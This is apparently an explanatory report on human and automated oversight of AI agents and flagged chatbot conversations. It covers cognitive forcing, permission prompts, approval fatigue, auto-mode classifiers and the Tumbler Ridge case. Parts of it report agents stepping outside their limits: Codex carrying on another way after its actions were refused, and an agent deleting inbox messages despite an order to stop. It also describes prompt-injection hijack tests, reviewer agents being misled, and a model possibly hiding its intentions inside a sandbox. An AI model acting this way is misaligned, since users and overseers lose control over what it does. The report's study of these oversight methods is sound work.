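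People also tend to respond more to the presence of an explanation than to its content. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that most people won't make the effort to check every explanation, so they rely on a general impression of how competent the system is. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles that language models play in human decisions, cites Steyvers and colleagues, who found that explanations led users to overestimate the accuracy of a model's answers.

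*AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced misplaced trust only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem alone. For example, a reviewer can easily check a dose if the explanation points to the line of the medical record where it appears. If the explanation only calls the dose "consistent with clinical guidelines", the reviewer has to find the guidelines and work out the dose.

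### Answering before seeing the machine's answer

A verdict can influence a reviewer even without an explanation. In 1974, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described anchoring, the tendency for an initial value to pull later estimates towards it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* applies the idea to oversight, noting that people are more likely to agree with an AI's decision if they see it before forming their own.

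*Bias by Necessity* (2026) reports an experiment in which 312 people saw an anchor either before or after the relevant information, then made numerical estimates. On average, the estimates lay 51% of the way from the anchor to the true value when the anchor came first and 68% when it came last, so the early anchor had a stronger effect. The late anchor still had some effect, which suggests that showing the anchor later reduces anchoring without removing it.

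Buçinca and colleagues tested several "cognitive forcing" methods, which make people think before accepting an AI's suggestion. The 199 participants saw photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting one that was lower in them. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, click a button to see it, or give their own answer first, which they could change after seeing the suggestion.

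The table shows how often participants found the high-carbohydrate ingredient:

| | No AI | Immediate suggestion and explanation | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

Forcing cut the share of wrong suggestions that people followed from 64% to 48%, but people still did much worse on those questions than they would have without any AI. Overall accuracy hardly changed, which implies that forcing also made people slightly less accurate when the AI was right. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment supports interrupting quick acceptance but doesn't show that having people answer first works better than the other two designs.

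A trial with a language model found no advantage in having doctors record their own assessment before seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors difficult diagnostic cases and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who consulted the AI from the start scored 85% on average. Those who recorded their own assessment first scored 75% at that stage and 82% after seeing the AI's. The final scores did not differ significantly, but doctors who used the AI from the start scored about nine percentage points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

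These results don't necessarily conflict with the experiment on meals. GPT-4 working alone scored at least as well as the doctors it assisted, so being influenced by its answers would usually have helped them. The published comparison doesn't separate the cases in which GPT-4 was wrong, where answering first should matter most. Among the doctors who answered first, consulting the AI improved the final decision in 52 cases and worsened it in 12.

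The order also affected the model. Doctors who answered first pasted their assessment into the chat along with the case, and the instructions told GPT-4 to analyse the case independently before considering it. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the model's list 48% of the time. When GPT-4 had not seen a doctor's answer, its list fully matched a doctor's initial three only 3% of the time. Agreement between doctor and model was therefore much weaker evidence than it appeared. It would be safer to generate the model's answer from the case alone and withhold it until the reviewer has committed to their own answer.

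### The choices on the form

The form a reviewer uses to record a decision can influence the outcome. Ali (2026), in *Who May Overrule the Agent?*, studied this with language models as the reviewers. Each task offered seven policies. The correct choice was the one closest to what everyone wanted among those that respected a limit protecting one person. The reviewer received another agent's proposal and filled in a form that always asked for a recommended policy.

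The reviewer could recommend the policy already proposed. But when Ali supplied 96 correct proposals, each of the two models tested replaced 85 of them with something worse. The form put all of these wrong overrides into effect immediately.

Ali then tried a form with three explicit choices: retain, replace or escalate. Neither of the two models escalated any case. Qwen3-8B kept all 48 correct proposals, but also kept 19 of the 48 proposals that broke the protective limit. Mistral Small replaced all 48 correct proposals.

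Restricting the reviewer's power worked more consistently than the new form. A replacement policy took effect only if the reviewer's record correctly showed that the proposal broke the limit and the replacement did not. Every correct proposal survived, but reviewers could no longer replace an acceptable proposal with a better one. With Mistral Small, the restriction blocked 30 such improvements in 48 cases.

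Both reviewers were small language models working on artificial tasks, so the results do not measure how people behave. But they give designers a reason to test whether human reviewers make needless changes when a form always asks for a correction, and whether an equally prominent "leave unchanged" button prevents this.

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) studied students on a university data science course. Each student wrote a short research proposal and received eight suggestions from GPT-4.1, four sound and four deliberately flawed. Of the students offered a button to accept everything, 32% used it. When students had to decide on each suggestion separately, 31% still accepted all eight.

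Requiring a written reason for each decision had a larger effect. In the main comparison of 129 students, it reduced acceptance of flawed suggestions from 65% to 41%. Acceptance of sound suggestions was 81% without reasons and 86% with them. That difference could be chance, but it shows no sign that students had simply become more suspicious of everything. All of them had seen a notice that AI-generated content can include mistakes, but it evidently did little for those who only had to click.

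Many of the written reasons were poor. One student accepted an invented theory with fictitious references because "extra evidence always nice", and some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same words, "Not really necessary". Those rejections were right, but the reasons don't show whether the students had noticed the flaws. Kath and colleagues describe software that could detect vague reasons and prompt moderators to clarify them. That might produce a better record, though a moderator could pass the check by writing a more elaborate excuse.

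### The cost of slowing reviewers down

Among students who did not accept every suggestion, having to write reasons raised the median time for eight suggestions from 121 seconds to 297, or about 22 extra seconds per suggestion. Half of the suggestions were flawed, so it took about three extra minutes to prevent a student from accepting one flawed suggestion. If only one suggestion in 100 were flawed and the requirement worked equally well, it would take about two and a half hours.

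Users may also dislike the designs that help them most. Participants in the experiment on meals rated the forcing designs as significantly more complex than immediate suggestions. Participants who liked and trusted the system more tended to do worse when it was wrong, so a satisfaction survey could lead a company to choose the less safe design.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) found in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* that extra work for the reviewer does not guarantee better decisions. They showed 214 people plans and drafts that GPT-4o had written for workplace tasks, some containing planted errors. Before judging a draft, one group had to identify the assumptions behind the plan, another had to consider what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a fourth answered no questions.

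People who were asked to examine assumptions accepted flawed drafts less often than those who were asked the what-if question, but neither group differed significantly from people who were asked neither. After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions group gave the least accurate feedback of all. The experiment therefore gives no firm reason to prefer either question to none. Participants rated the what-if question as more helpful.

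The benefits may also depend on the reviewer. Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition, which is how much a person enjoys demanding thought. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct meal replacements from 2% to 11% among people who scored high, but produced no clear improvement among those who scored low. *AI Watchdog* cites another experiment, with 373 participants, in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias in judgements about whether psychiatric patients would become violent. The designs did particularly little for people with a low need for cognition.

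These drawbacks are a reason to use slower screens only where a mistake would do serious harm. Mitchell and colleagues call for friction at strategic points, and Jerry and colleagues want the amount of review to match the risk. In the earlier example with the stricter threshold, nine reviewers handled 1,080 flags a day at three minutes each. Doubling the time for every flag would require 18 reviewers, while doubling it only for the most consequential tenth would require about ten.

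The company still has to decide which cases belong in that tenth. If it selects them by the model's confidence, mistakes made with high confidence will go to the quick screen. It can avoid this by using the slower screen whenever the decision would have serious consequences. A reviewer would then have to examine the evidence and write a reason before disabling an account or contacting the police, however confident the model appears. Dismissing a flag about a grave danger needs the same steps, because a reviewer who wrongly dismisses a planned attack never reaches the screen for contacting the police.

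## How users approve an agent's actions

A coding agent proposes an action, receives the result and proposes the next one, sometimes hundreds of times in a single task. Anthropic's *Permission modes*, part of the manual for Claude Code, describes a Manual setting in which the program stops to ask for the user's approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network.

Suppose a programmer asks the agent why a test is failing. The agent can read and search the project's files without approval. To run the test, it proposes the command `npm test`, and the program shows a permission prompt before running the command. If the programmer approves, the command runs on their computer. If the programmer refuses, the agent receives the refusal, along with any note the programmer attached.

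The prompt may also offer to approve the command and stop asking about it. Choosing this saves an allow-rule, which lets matching commands run without a prompt. According to Anthropic, a rule saved for a command is permanent in that project folder, while a saved approval for editing files ends with the session. An approval given during one task can therefore still apply to matching commands months later.

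Refusing an action restricts an agent less than users may expect, because the agent can still pursue the same goal in another way. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, which then stopped asking and carried on in a different way. The interviewee couldn't tell whether Codex was still respecting the limit they had set. Salerno and colleagues recommend giving users separate ways to refuse a single action and to rule out a whole approach.

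Users may not know what they are approving, because the prompt shows the command and not its effects. The command `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but it runs whatever code the file `setup.py` contains. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging files and finds that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of those cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, with some cases involving both. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often prompts prevent damage.

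### Plans, interruptions and finished work

Users can also approve a plan before the agent carries it out. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent explores the project and writes a plan, but normally cannot edit the source code until the user accepts the plan. The user can accept it and let the agent proceed with automatic checks, accept it but approve each edit by hand, or ask for changes.

Users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, partly because a plan describes the approach in ordinary language, which users can compare with what they wanted. A rejection may also just be a request for revision. The 39% rejection rate shows that users don't approve every plan by habit, but it doesn't show that they catch dangerous ones. A user may also approve a sensible plan to clear out old files, and the agent may then choose the wrong folder when carrying it out.

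To interrupt a run, the user has to notice a problem without being prompted. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57% said they watch the output and step in when needed. The most common reason for stepping in, chosen by 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction. Only 34% said they had stepped in because of a risky or destructive command.

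An interruption can also come too late. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a safety researcher who told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent started deleting messages from her inbox anyway and ignored her instruction to stop. A permission prompt is stronger than a written request, which the model has to interpret, because the surrounding program holds the action until the user answers.

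Finished work is easier to judge, because the user sees a list of changed lines instead of a stream of commands. But some actions leave no trace in the code, such as reading a password file or sending data to another computer. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The figure for other developers was 67%, a difference that could be due to chance. Only 20% of all respondents logged or audited what their agents did.

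### Approval fatigue and broad rules

Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that follows repeated requests for approval. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 48% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skim them and 21% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

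A high approval rate is weak evidence of fatigue, because most requests are harmless. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the user approval rate at 93% in March, and the August figure was 97%. OpenAI's automated reviewer for Codex, which does not get tired, approves about 99% of the actions it checks. Only responses to dangerous requests can show whether reviewers are paying attention.

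The rules that users create to avoid prompts are stronger evidence. Anthropic reports that, in June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had manually written an allow-rule for shell commands. It adds that 5% allow any command and another 43% have a rule such as `python:*`, which allows any command that starts with "python". In practice, a rule like `python:*` is nearly as permissive as allowing any command, because an agent can write a Python script that deletes files or uploads data and then run it without a prompt.

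Anthropic's wording leaves it unclear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all users or only of those who wrote a rule. If they are shares of all users, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote a very broad one. Otherwise, about 24% of users have such a rule. Either way, many people who appear to approve commands one by one have exempted the most powerful commands from review. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts switched off.

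Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, report that a sizable minority of users inside OpenAI allowed every command beginning with "python". One user had pre-approved a command that starts another Codex session with its approvals turned off.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a review of approval designs, notes that "always allow" options reduce fatigue by silently widening what the user trusts. Yan tested whether rules in plain language would work better. In the experiment, 113 people with no professional software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and purchases. Of the agent's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and seven, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass, went beyond them.

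Participants who reviewed each action individually blocked 60% of the unrequested ones. Another group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories, such as spending money and deleting things. This group blocked only 40%, mainly because its members chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions when prompted.

The experiment doesn't explain why setting rules made people more permissive. Yan also added participants to the rules group after the initial random assignment, so the groups may have differed from the start. Some approvals may not have been mistakes. Among people who reviewed each action individually, 30 of 34 let the agent call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travellers would welcome even without having asked for it.

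### The experiment with 1,053 testers

To measure directly how much attention people pay to permission prompts, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved it, and approving it did not run anything dangerous.

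Testers stopped the command in 143 cases, a catch rate of 13.6%. The classifier behind auto mode, the setting in which software makes these decisions, stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' catch rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people blocked only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining figures follow from these:

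| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a command had to pass both checks, the person and the classifier together would stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone. If one permission prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and people answer every prompt as a second check, they would answer about 175,000 prompts for each extra dangerous command they stopped. At five seconds per prompt, that is more than 240 hours of work.

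A second check adds the most protection when it makes different mistakes from the first. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have caught about 16 (13.6%) of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, but they caught six. They caught 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked and only 5.2% of those it allowed, which suggests that some commands were harder for both to recognise. People often estimate the strength of combined checks by multiplying their miss rates, but that would make this pair look safer than it was.

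The testers' low catch rate matters more than the overlap, since independent errors would have led to only ten more catches. If people had caught 60% of the 116, as Yan's participants did with unrequested actions, they would have added about 70 catches.

### How far the result carries

Anthropic was testing its own product and benefits when users leave the agent running. It reports that business customers who use auto mode produce about 25% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review). A vendor ran the sessions, but the standard was Anthropic's own classifier, and people performed poorly against it.

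The testers were also not working on their own projects. A programmer has more to lose from a command that would delete their own database, and is more likely to recognise the database's name, so the experiment probably understates what an attentive owner would catch. The fall from 17% to 5% is consistent with fatigue, but Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at a random point. If it didn't, people who answered prompts quickly may simply have been more likely to reach 50.

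Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands, so their 13.6% catch rate could partly reflect indiscriminate refusals. As a rough comparison, ordinary users refuse 3% of prompts. If the testers refused harmless commands at the same rate, they recognised some danger early in a session, but their 5% catch rate by the end was barely better than refusing at random. Anthropic also does not report the classifier's false alarm rate in this experiment.

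Yan's experiment shows that 13.6% is not a fixed limit on human attention. Its participants had only 18 decisions to make, read descriptions in ordinary language, and had supervision as their main task. Unrequested actions were also common, making up seven of the 18. Even so, the group that judged every action let through 40% of the unrequested ones.

Showing participants fewer prompts did not improve the catch rate. In a third group, a language model approved eight harmless actions and sent the other ten, including all seven unrequested ones, to the participant. These participants blocked 54% of the unrequested actions, no better than the people who answered all 18 prompts.

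### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also compared the two arrangements in ordinary use, using Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety software had flagged. All the sessions came from accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model judged how explicitly the user had asked for the action and rated the severity of any harm from 0 to 10, where 7 meant harm on the scale of deleting rows from a live company database.

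Among flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained harm of at least that severity that the user had not explicitly requested. Comparing the modes across all sessions also depends on how often the software flagged each kind. For example, if each mode had 100,000 sessions and the software flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 auto mode sessions, more of the flagged sessions with such harm would be in auto mode (72) than in manual mode (63).

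Users also chose their own mode, and those doing the riskiest work may have preferred manual approval. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, describes an engineer who switches out of auto mode whenever a session touches live infrastructure. If many people do the same, manual sessions will contain more serious harm even if manual approval is safer for any given task.

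Saved allow-rules also apply in manual sessions, so some harmful actions there may have run without a prompt. The comparison is therefore between auto mode and manual approval as people configure it, including broad allow-rules. It is useful for choosing a default setting, but it can't measure how well people judge the prompts they read.

### When the classifier decides first

In auto mode, Claude Code checks the user's own rules before using the classifier, so a rule that forbids a command or requires a prompt still applies. However, it ignores broad allow-rules such as `python:*`, because they would let commands skip the classifier. It automatically approves most file reading and most edits inside the project folder. Almost everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.

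Anthropic says the classifier works in two stages. A fast filter first decides whether to block an action, leaning towards blocking. If it flags the action, the model reviews the same material again and reasons before deciding. At the launch in March 2026, the second stage cut false alarms from 8.5% to 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees. But it also raised the miss rate from about 7% to 17% on 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted.

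The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't argue it into approving something, and hostile instructions on a web page can't reach it directly. However, the classifier sometimes lacks evidence. If an agent proposes to cancel "job abc123", the classifier can't determine whether the agent found that name in a search or made it up.

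When the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer approach. The user receives a notification and can approve the blocked action for another attempt. If repeated blocks bring back the permission prompts, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. In an unattended run, no one is available to approve the action, so it stays blocked and the agent keeps working.

This arrangement mostly sends people the actions the classifier has blocked, so they can correct its false alarms but seldom see the dangerous actions it misses. They can also override a correct block. In the experiment, testers approved 800 of the 937 dangerous commands that the classifier stopped, or 85%. Users would probably look more closely at a rare prompt that follows several blocks, but Anthropic reports no measurements of how well they judge such prompts.

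Users can also set limits in conversation, for example by writing "don't push" to tell the agent not to upload its changes. The classifier treats such a limit as a reason to block an action, but the limit can be lost when the program compresses a long conversation to save space. Compression does not remove a saved deny-rule.

### Codex and its sandbox

OpenAI's Codex starts in a sandbox, a technical barrier within which it can read files, edit a chosen folder and run local commands without approval. It needs permission to reach the network or change files elsewhere. The user decides whether to give permission in manual mode, while a separate AI agent decides in Auto-review mode, which OpenAI released in April 2026.

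Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 Codex actions from use inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed within the sandbox, and the other 720 would each have interrupted a person in manual mode. The reviewer agent approved 713 of the 720 and refused seven. Codex then found a safer way to continue in four of the refused cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

In OpenAI's tests, the reviewer agent caught 90.3% of artificial cases in which an agent exceeded its instructions. OpenAI did not test people on the same cases, so it has no comparison like Anthropic's. The reviewer also approved 99.1% of a sample of real actions that users had approved. OpenAI offers this as evidence that the system rarely gets in the way. It would be poor evidence of safety, since some of those users may have approved the actions without reading them.

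The sandbox limits how far damage can spread, but nobody reviews what the agent does inside it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could cause harm there, or write a request that looks harmless. They also found cases where the reviewer agent could be misled into approving a command. OpenAI still sends some decisions to the user, including those under *Auto-review*'s exception for Computer Use, which lets the agent operate other apps.

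Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, an outside testing company, to compare the two products. The testers hid hostile instructions in material that the agent would read and made 720 attempts to hijack each model. None succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review.

The result is weak evidence about which approval system is better. Without any approval system, attacks on the latest Claude models succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average, so there were almost none for auto mode to stop. In Codex, attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access, and Auto-review reduced that rate by more than two-thirds.

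### When only the user knows the limit

Independent researchers found much weaker performance on actions that look ordinary but affect the wrong thing. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave 128 software operations tasks to the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old experiment files within a range of ticket numbers. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't mention this restriction.

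The researchers recorded what each product's automatic checker decided. They later submitted the same actions again, after adding a sentence to the request that stated which things the agent could change:

| | Claude Code | Codex | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden actions approved, original request | 13 of 24 (54%) | 78 of 84 (93%) | 28 of 35 (80%) |
| Permitted actions blocked, original request | 19 of 52 (37%) | 12 of 116 (10%) | 15 of 49 (31%) |
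| Forbidden actions approved, limits stated | 8% | 20–26% | 20% |
| Permitted actions blocked, limits stated | 2% | 3% | 2% |

With the original requests, no checker blocked forbidden actions significantly more often than permitted ones. Repeated checks of the same 24 Claude Code actions also gave inconsistent results, with 10, 13 and 16 misses. A stronger model didn't reliably help. Misses fell to one with Claude Opus 5.5, but only because it refused to answer in the second stage and Claude Code treats a refusal as a block.

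The main problem was missing information. Of the 143 forbidden actions, 132 broke a limit that appeared in neither the request nor anything the agent had read. No checker could have known those limits, so the figures don't contradict the 89% that Anthropic measured on clearly dangerous commands. A user could have known them, and an attentive person might have noticed a colleague's name on a file, but Yang and colleagues did not test people on these actions.

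Users can state their limits with less effort at the start. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action in 384 runs. But the researchers wrote those statements from the answer key, whereas a user has to think of the relevant limit before anything has gone wrong. Yan's participants mostly put off such decisions by choosing "ask".

### Where manual approval remains

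On October 22, 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans. Enterprise administrators would receive notice before the change reached their accounts. Anthropic notes that its published data are specific to Claude Code. The data don't show how well the classifier detects an unwanted email or purchase, where the harm may depend on a relationship or preference the user never described.

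Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production infrastructure (the systems that customers are using). It warns in its documentation that auto mode "does not guarantee safety". The customers Vorwerck describes also keep manual approval for some actions. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, checks each action by hand when working on live cloud systems. An engineer at Nuro returns to manual approval when the agent comments on colleagues' code, and a manager at Garner Health has set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic chose these customers to promote the product, so their examples illustrate sensible uses of manual approval but don't show how common those uses are.

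Manual approval may work better when people reserve it for a few serious decisions, since they would face fewer prompts and know why each one matters. But people don't always pay close attention when the stakes are high. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers working on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than other developers did for six of seven types of action. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action this way, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers accounted for how often and how long people had used agents.

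These are self-reports from volunteers, and developers with more demanding jobs may face more prompts. Still, they are a reason to make the important prompts rarer and easier to judge. Salerno and colleagues suggest that a prompt should show whether and how the user can undo the action, and that irreversible actions should require a further confirmation. A user would then see whether a deletion removes a backed-up file or permanently removes the only copy.

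## How safety staff review flagged conversations

Safety staff usually read a flagged conversation after the model has answered, whereas a permission prompt stops an agent before it acts. Staff therefore have to judge what the user might do next. OpenAI published its procedure for reviewing flagged ChatGPT conversations on April 28, 2026, eleven weeks after a user it had banned killed eight people in Canada.

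### From flag to decision

OpenAI flags content using classifiers, lists of blocked terms, and reasoning models, which are language models that work through a problem before answering. It also uses hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known harmful files. Users can report chats shared with them. According to OpenAI's *How we identify problematic content on our services for individuals*, automated systems and trained staff assess these reports.

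A conversation reaches staff only if the company is looking for that type of harm. In early 2025, OpenAI's investigators searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but not for signs of self-harm or distress, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times.

The reviewer considers the flagged conversation and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour. OpenAI asks reviewers to decide whether the user broke its rules and whether the user may commit violence. A reviewer can usually answer the first question by comparing the text with the policy. The second requires predicting what a stranger will do, and the reviewer learns about the user's state of mind and access to weapons only if the user mentions them. OpenAI bans people for breaking the rules but calls the police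 only when it expects violence, so it bans many users without reporting them.

If a case shows signs of serious harm, the reviewer escalates it for a longer investigation, in which staff rate the overall risk against "structured criteria". Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. OpenAI did not list the criteria in its post, so outsiders can't tell how staff weigh one warning sign against another.

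Suppose a user spends three evenings writing scenes in which a character attacks an office. On the third evening, the character has the user's own job and the victim has the name of a real manager. A classifier that scores each message alone may label them all as fiction, while a reviewer who reads all three evenings can notice that the story is getting closer to the user's life. There is now a target but no weapon or date. Staff can still refer the case under OpenAI's current criteria, which don't require a user to spell out the target, means and timing of an attack. They would have to decide whether other details, such as a remark about losing the job that morning, make violence likely soon.

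OpenAI says its reviewers work in secure systems, have limited access to user information and must keep it confidential. Anthropic has a more specific safeguard, an unalterable log of reviewers' access. The log can help catch an employee who reads chats out of curiosity, but only if someone checks it.

### Telling a parent or another adult

OpenAI can also alert parents who have linked their ChatGPT account to their teenager's. Linking lets parents change the teenager's settings but not read the conversations. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes an exception for rare cases in which software and trained reviewers detect possible signs of serious self-harm. The company may then notify the parents, sharing only what they or the emergency services need to keep the teenager safe. Two months earlier, OpenAI had described human review only for threats to other people.

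The notice goes out by email, text message, push notification or all three. *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT's limits on weapons and past mass attacks* (Constantin, 2026) reports that since July 2026, OpenAI has also alerted parents with linked accounts when it closes a teenager's account over violence. OpenAI is working on a similar alert for temporary suspensions, which it may impose after ChatGPT has ended several chats with someone who seems fixated on violence.

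OpenAI announced in April 2026 that it would soon let adult users name a trusted contact, who would receive a notice when the user might need support. It did not say in that announcement whether a person would check each case first or how quickly the notice would go out. Human review could prevent false alarms, such as a notice to a novelist's sister prompted by a fictional character's suicide. But it also adds a delay, and a notice held overnight may arrive too late for someone in immediate danger.

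These notices can be sent only if the user has already linked an account or named a contact. Telling that person may also be unsafe. A teenager may be in distress because of a parent, and someone planning violence may intend to attack their own household first.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

In June 2025, OpenAI's software flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, who had spent several days describing scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT. The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation, reports that about a dozen employees discussed the messages. Some took them as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police.

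OpenAI banned the account, but its managers decided not to report the activity to anyone outside the company. A spokeswoman later said the activity did not meet the company's threshold for a report, which was a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

Van Rootselaar continued with a second account. On February 10, 2026, aged 18, she killed her mother and her 11-year-old half-brother at home, then went to Tumbler Ridge Secondary School and killed an education assistant and five students aged 12 and 13. She injured 27 other people and killed herself. The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026) calls the attack Canada's deadliest school shooting since 1989. OpenAI found the second account only after her name became public, and then shared it with the police.

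O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the company's reasons in a letter to the Canadian government on February 26. She wrote that human reviewers had considered both a ban and a police referral, and that "based on what we could see at that time" they had found no credible and imminent planning. She called referrals difficult decisions that set users' privacy against public safety. She also wrote that OpenAI had since made its criteria more flexible and would make a report if it discovered the same account today. The company promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and periodic checks of the thresholds at which its software flags possible violence.

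OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town in a letter dated April 23, writing that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology necessary but "grossly insufficient". The Next Web noted that Altman did not mention that employees had recommended a report.

Victims, their families and the provincial government have sued OpenAI in California. In early December a judge ordered the company to make the conversations public, according to CP24's *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The judge rejected most of the redactions, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). CBS News' *How ChatGPT helped fuel the Tumbler Ridge shooter's violent fantasies* (2026) reports that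 court filings released on December 8 indicate Van Rootselaar had played out a school shooting with ChatGPT dozens of times.

### Detection, judgement, threshold and authority

*Mass Murderer's Chilling ChatGPT Logs Revealed* (Dupré, 2026) reports that in December 2024, six months before OpenAI banned her, Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT that she wanted to carry out a "historical shooting". The Next Web argues that "the detection worked" and that OpenAI failed only afterwards, which is true of the June 2025 flag but not of this earlier conversation. After the ban, OpenAI's system for recognising returning users missed her second account. This was a serious gap because the ban was the only action the company had taken, and she could keep using ChatGPT without OpenAI's knowledge.

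The staff who discussed the case disagreed about how dangerous she was. OpenAI has not made clear whether they read the message from December 2024. If it was in the flagged account and they never opened it, reviewers need to see more of a user's history. If they read it and took it for fantasy, reviewers need help interpreting what they see. OpenAI's decision to bring in mental health and behavioural experts addresses the second problem.

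In August 2025, OpenAI said it might refer "an imminent threat of serious physical harm to others" to the police. In April 2026, it said it notifies the police of "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Practice has changed more than the wording, mainly because staff no longer require the user to discuss a target, a method and a time.

The published wording still includes "imminent", which fits this case badly. Van Rootselaar attacked about eight months after the ban, so the managers may have been right that no attack was imminent in June 2025. If OpenAI would refer the same account today, its staff must now be reading the word more broadly, or treating a fixation on mass violence as enough to suggest that an attack could come at any time. A reviewer who took the word literally might still decide not to report.

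The Next Web presents the looser reporting criteria as a response to the shooting, but O'Leary wrote on February 26 that OpenAI had worked with experts to refine them "several months ago", which probably means before the attack. OpenAI could have applied the new criteria to old cases at that time. It would have needed to reread only the banned accounts that staff had considered reporting but had not reported. O'Leary did not say whether the company did this.

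The employees who wanted to warn the police could not do so on the company's behalf. In the terms used by Sterz and colleagues, they had the intention to reduce the risk and at least some of the relevant knowledge, but no causal power over the referral. O'Leary's letter does not change who makes that decision, so managers can still refuse, although a lower threshold makes a refusal less likely.

If every reviewer could call the police, a single alarmed employee could send armed officers to the home of someone writing a thriller. Managers can also compare cases and apply one standard. OpenAI could keep the decision with managers but require anyone who rejects a recommendation to record why and get a second opinion. If it had done so in June 2025, the disagreement would have led to a second review.

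### What hindsight adds

The reviewers in June 2025 did not know that a shooting would follow, as readers of these conversations do now, and they could not see anything written after the ban. Dupré reports, for example, that Van Rootselaar told ChatGPT several months before the shooting that she owned semi-automatic rifles. If she wrote that in the second account, it has no bearing on whether staff misjudged the first. News reports also quote the most disturbing passages from many thousands of exchanges, whereas a reviewer would have read those passages among much duller material.

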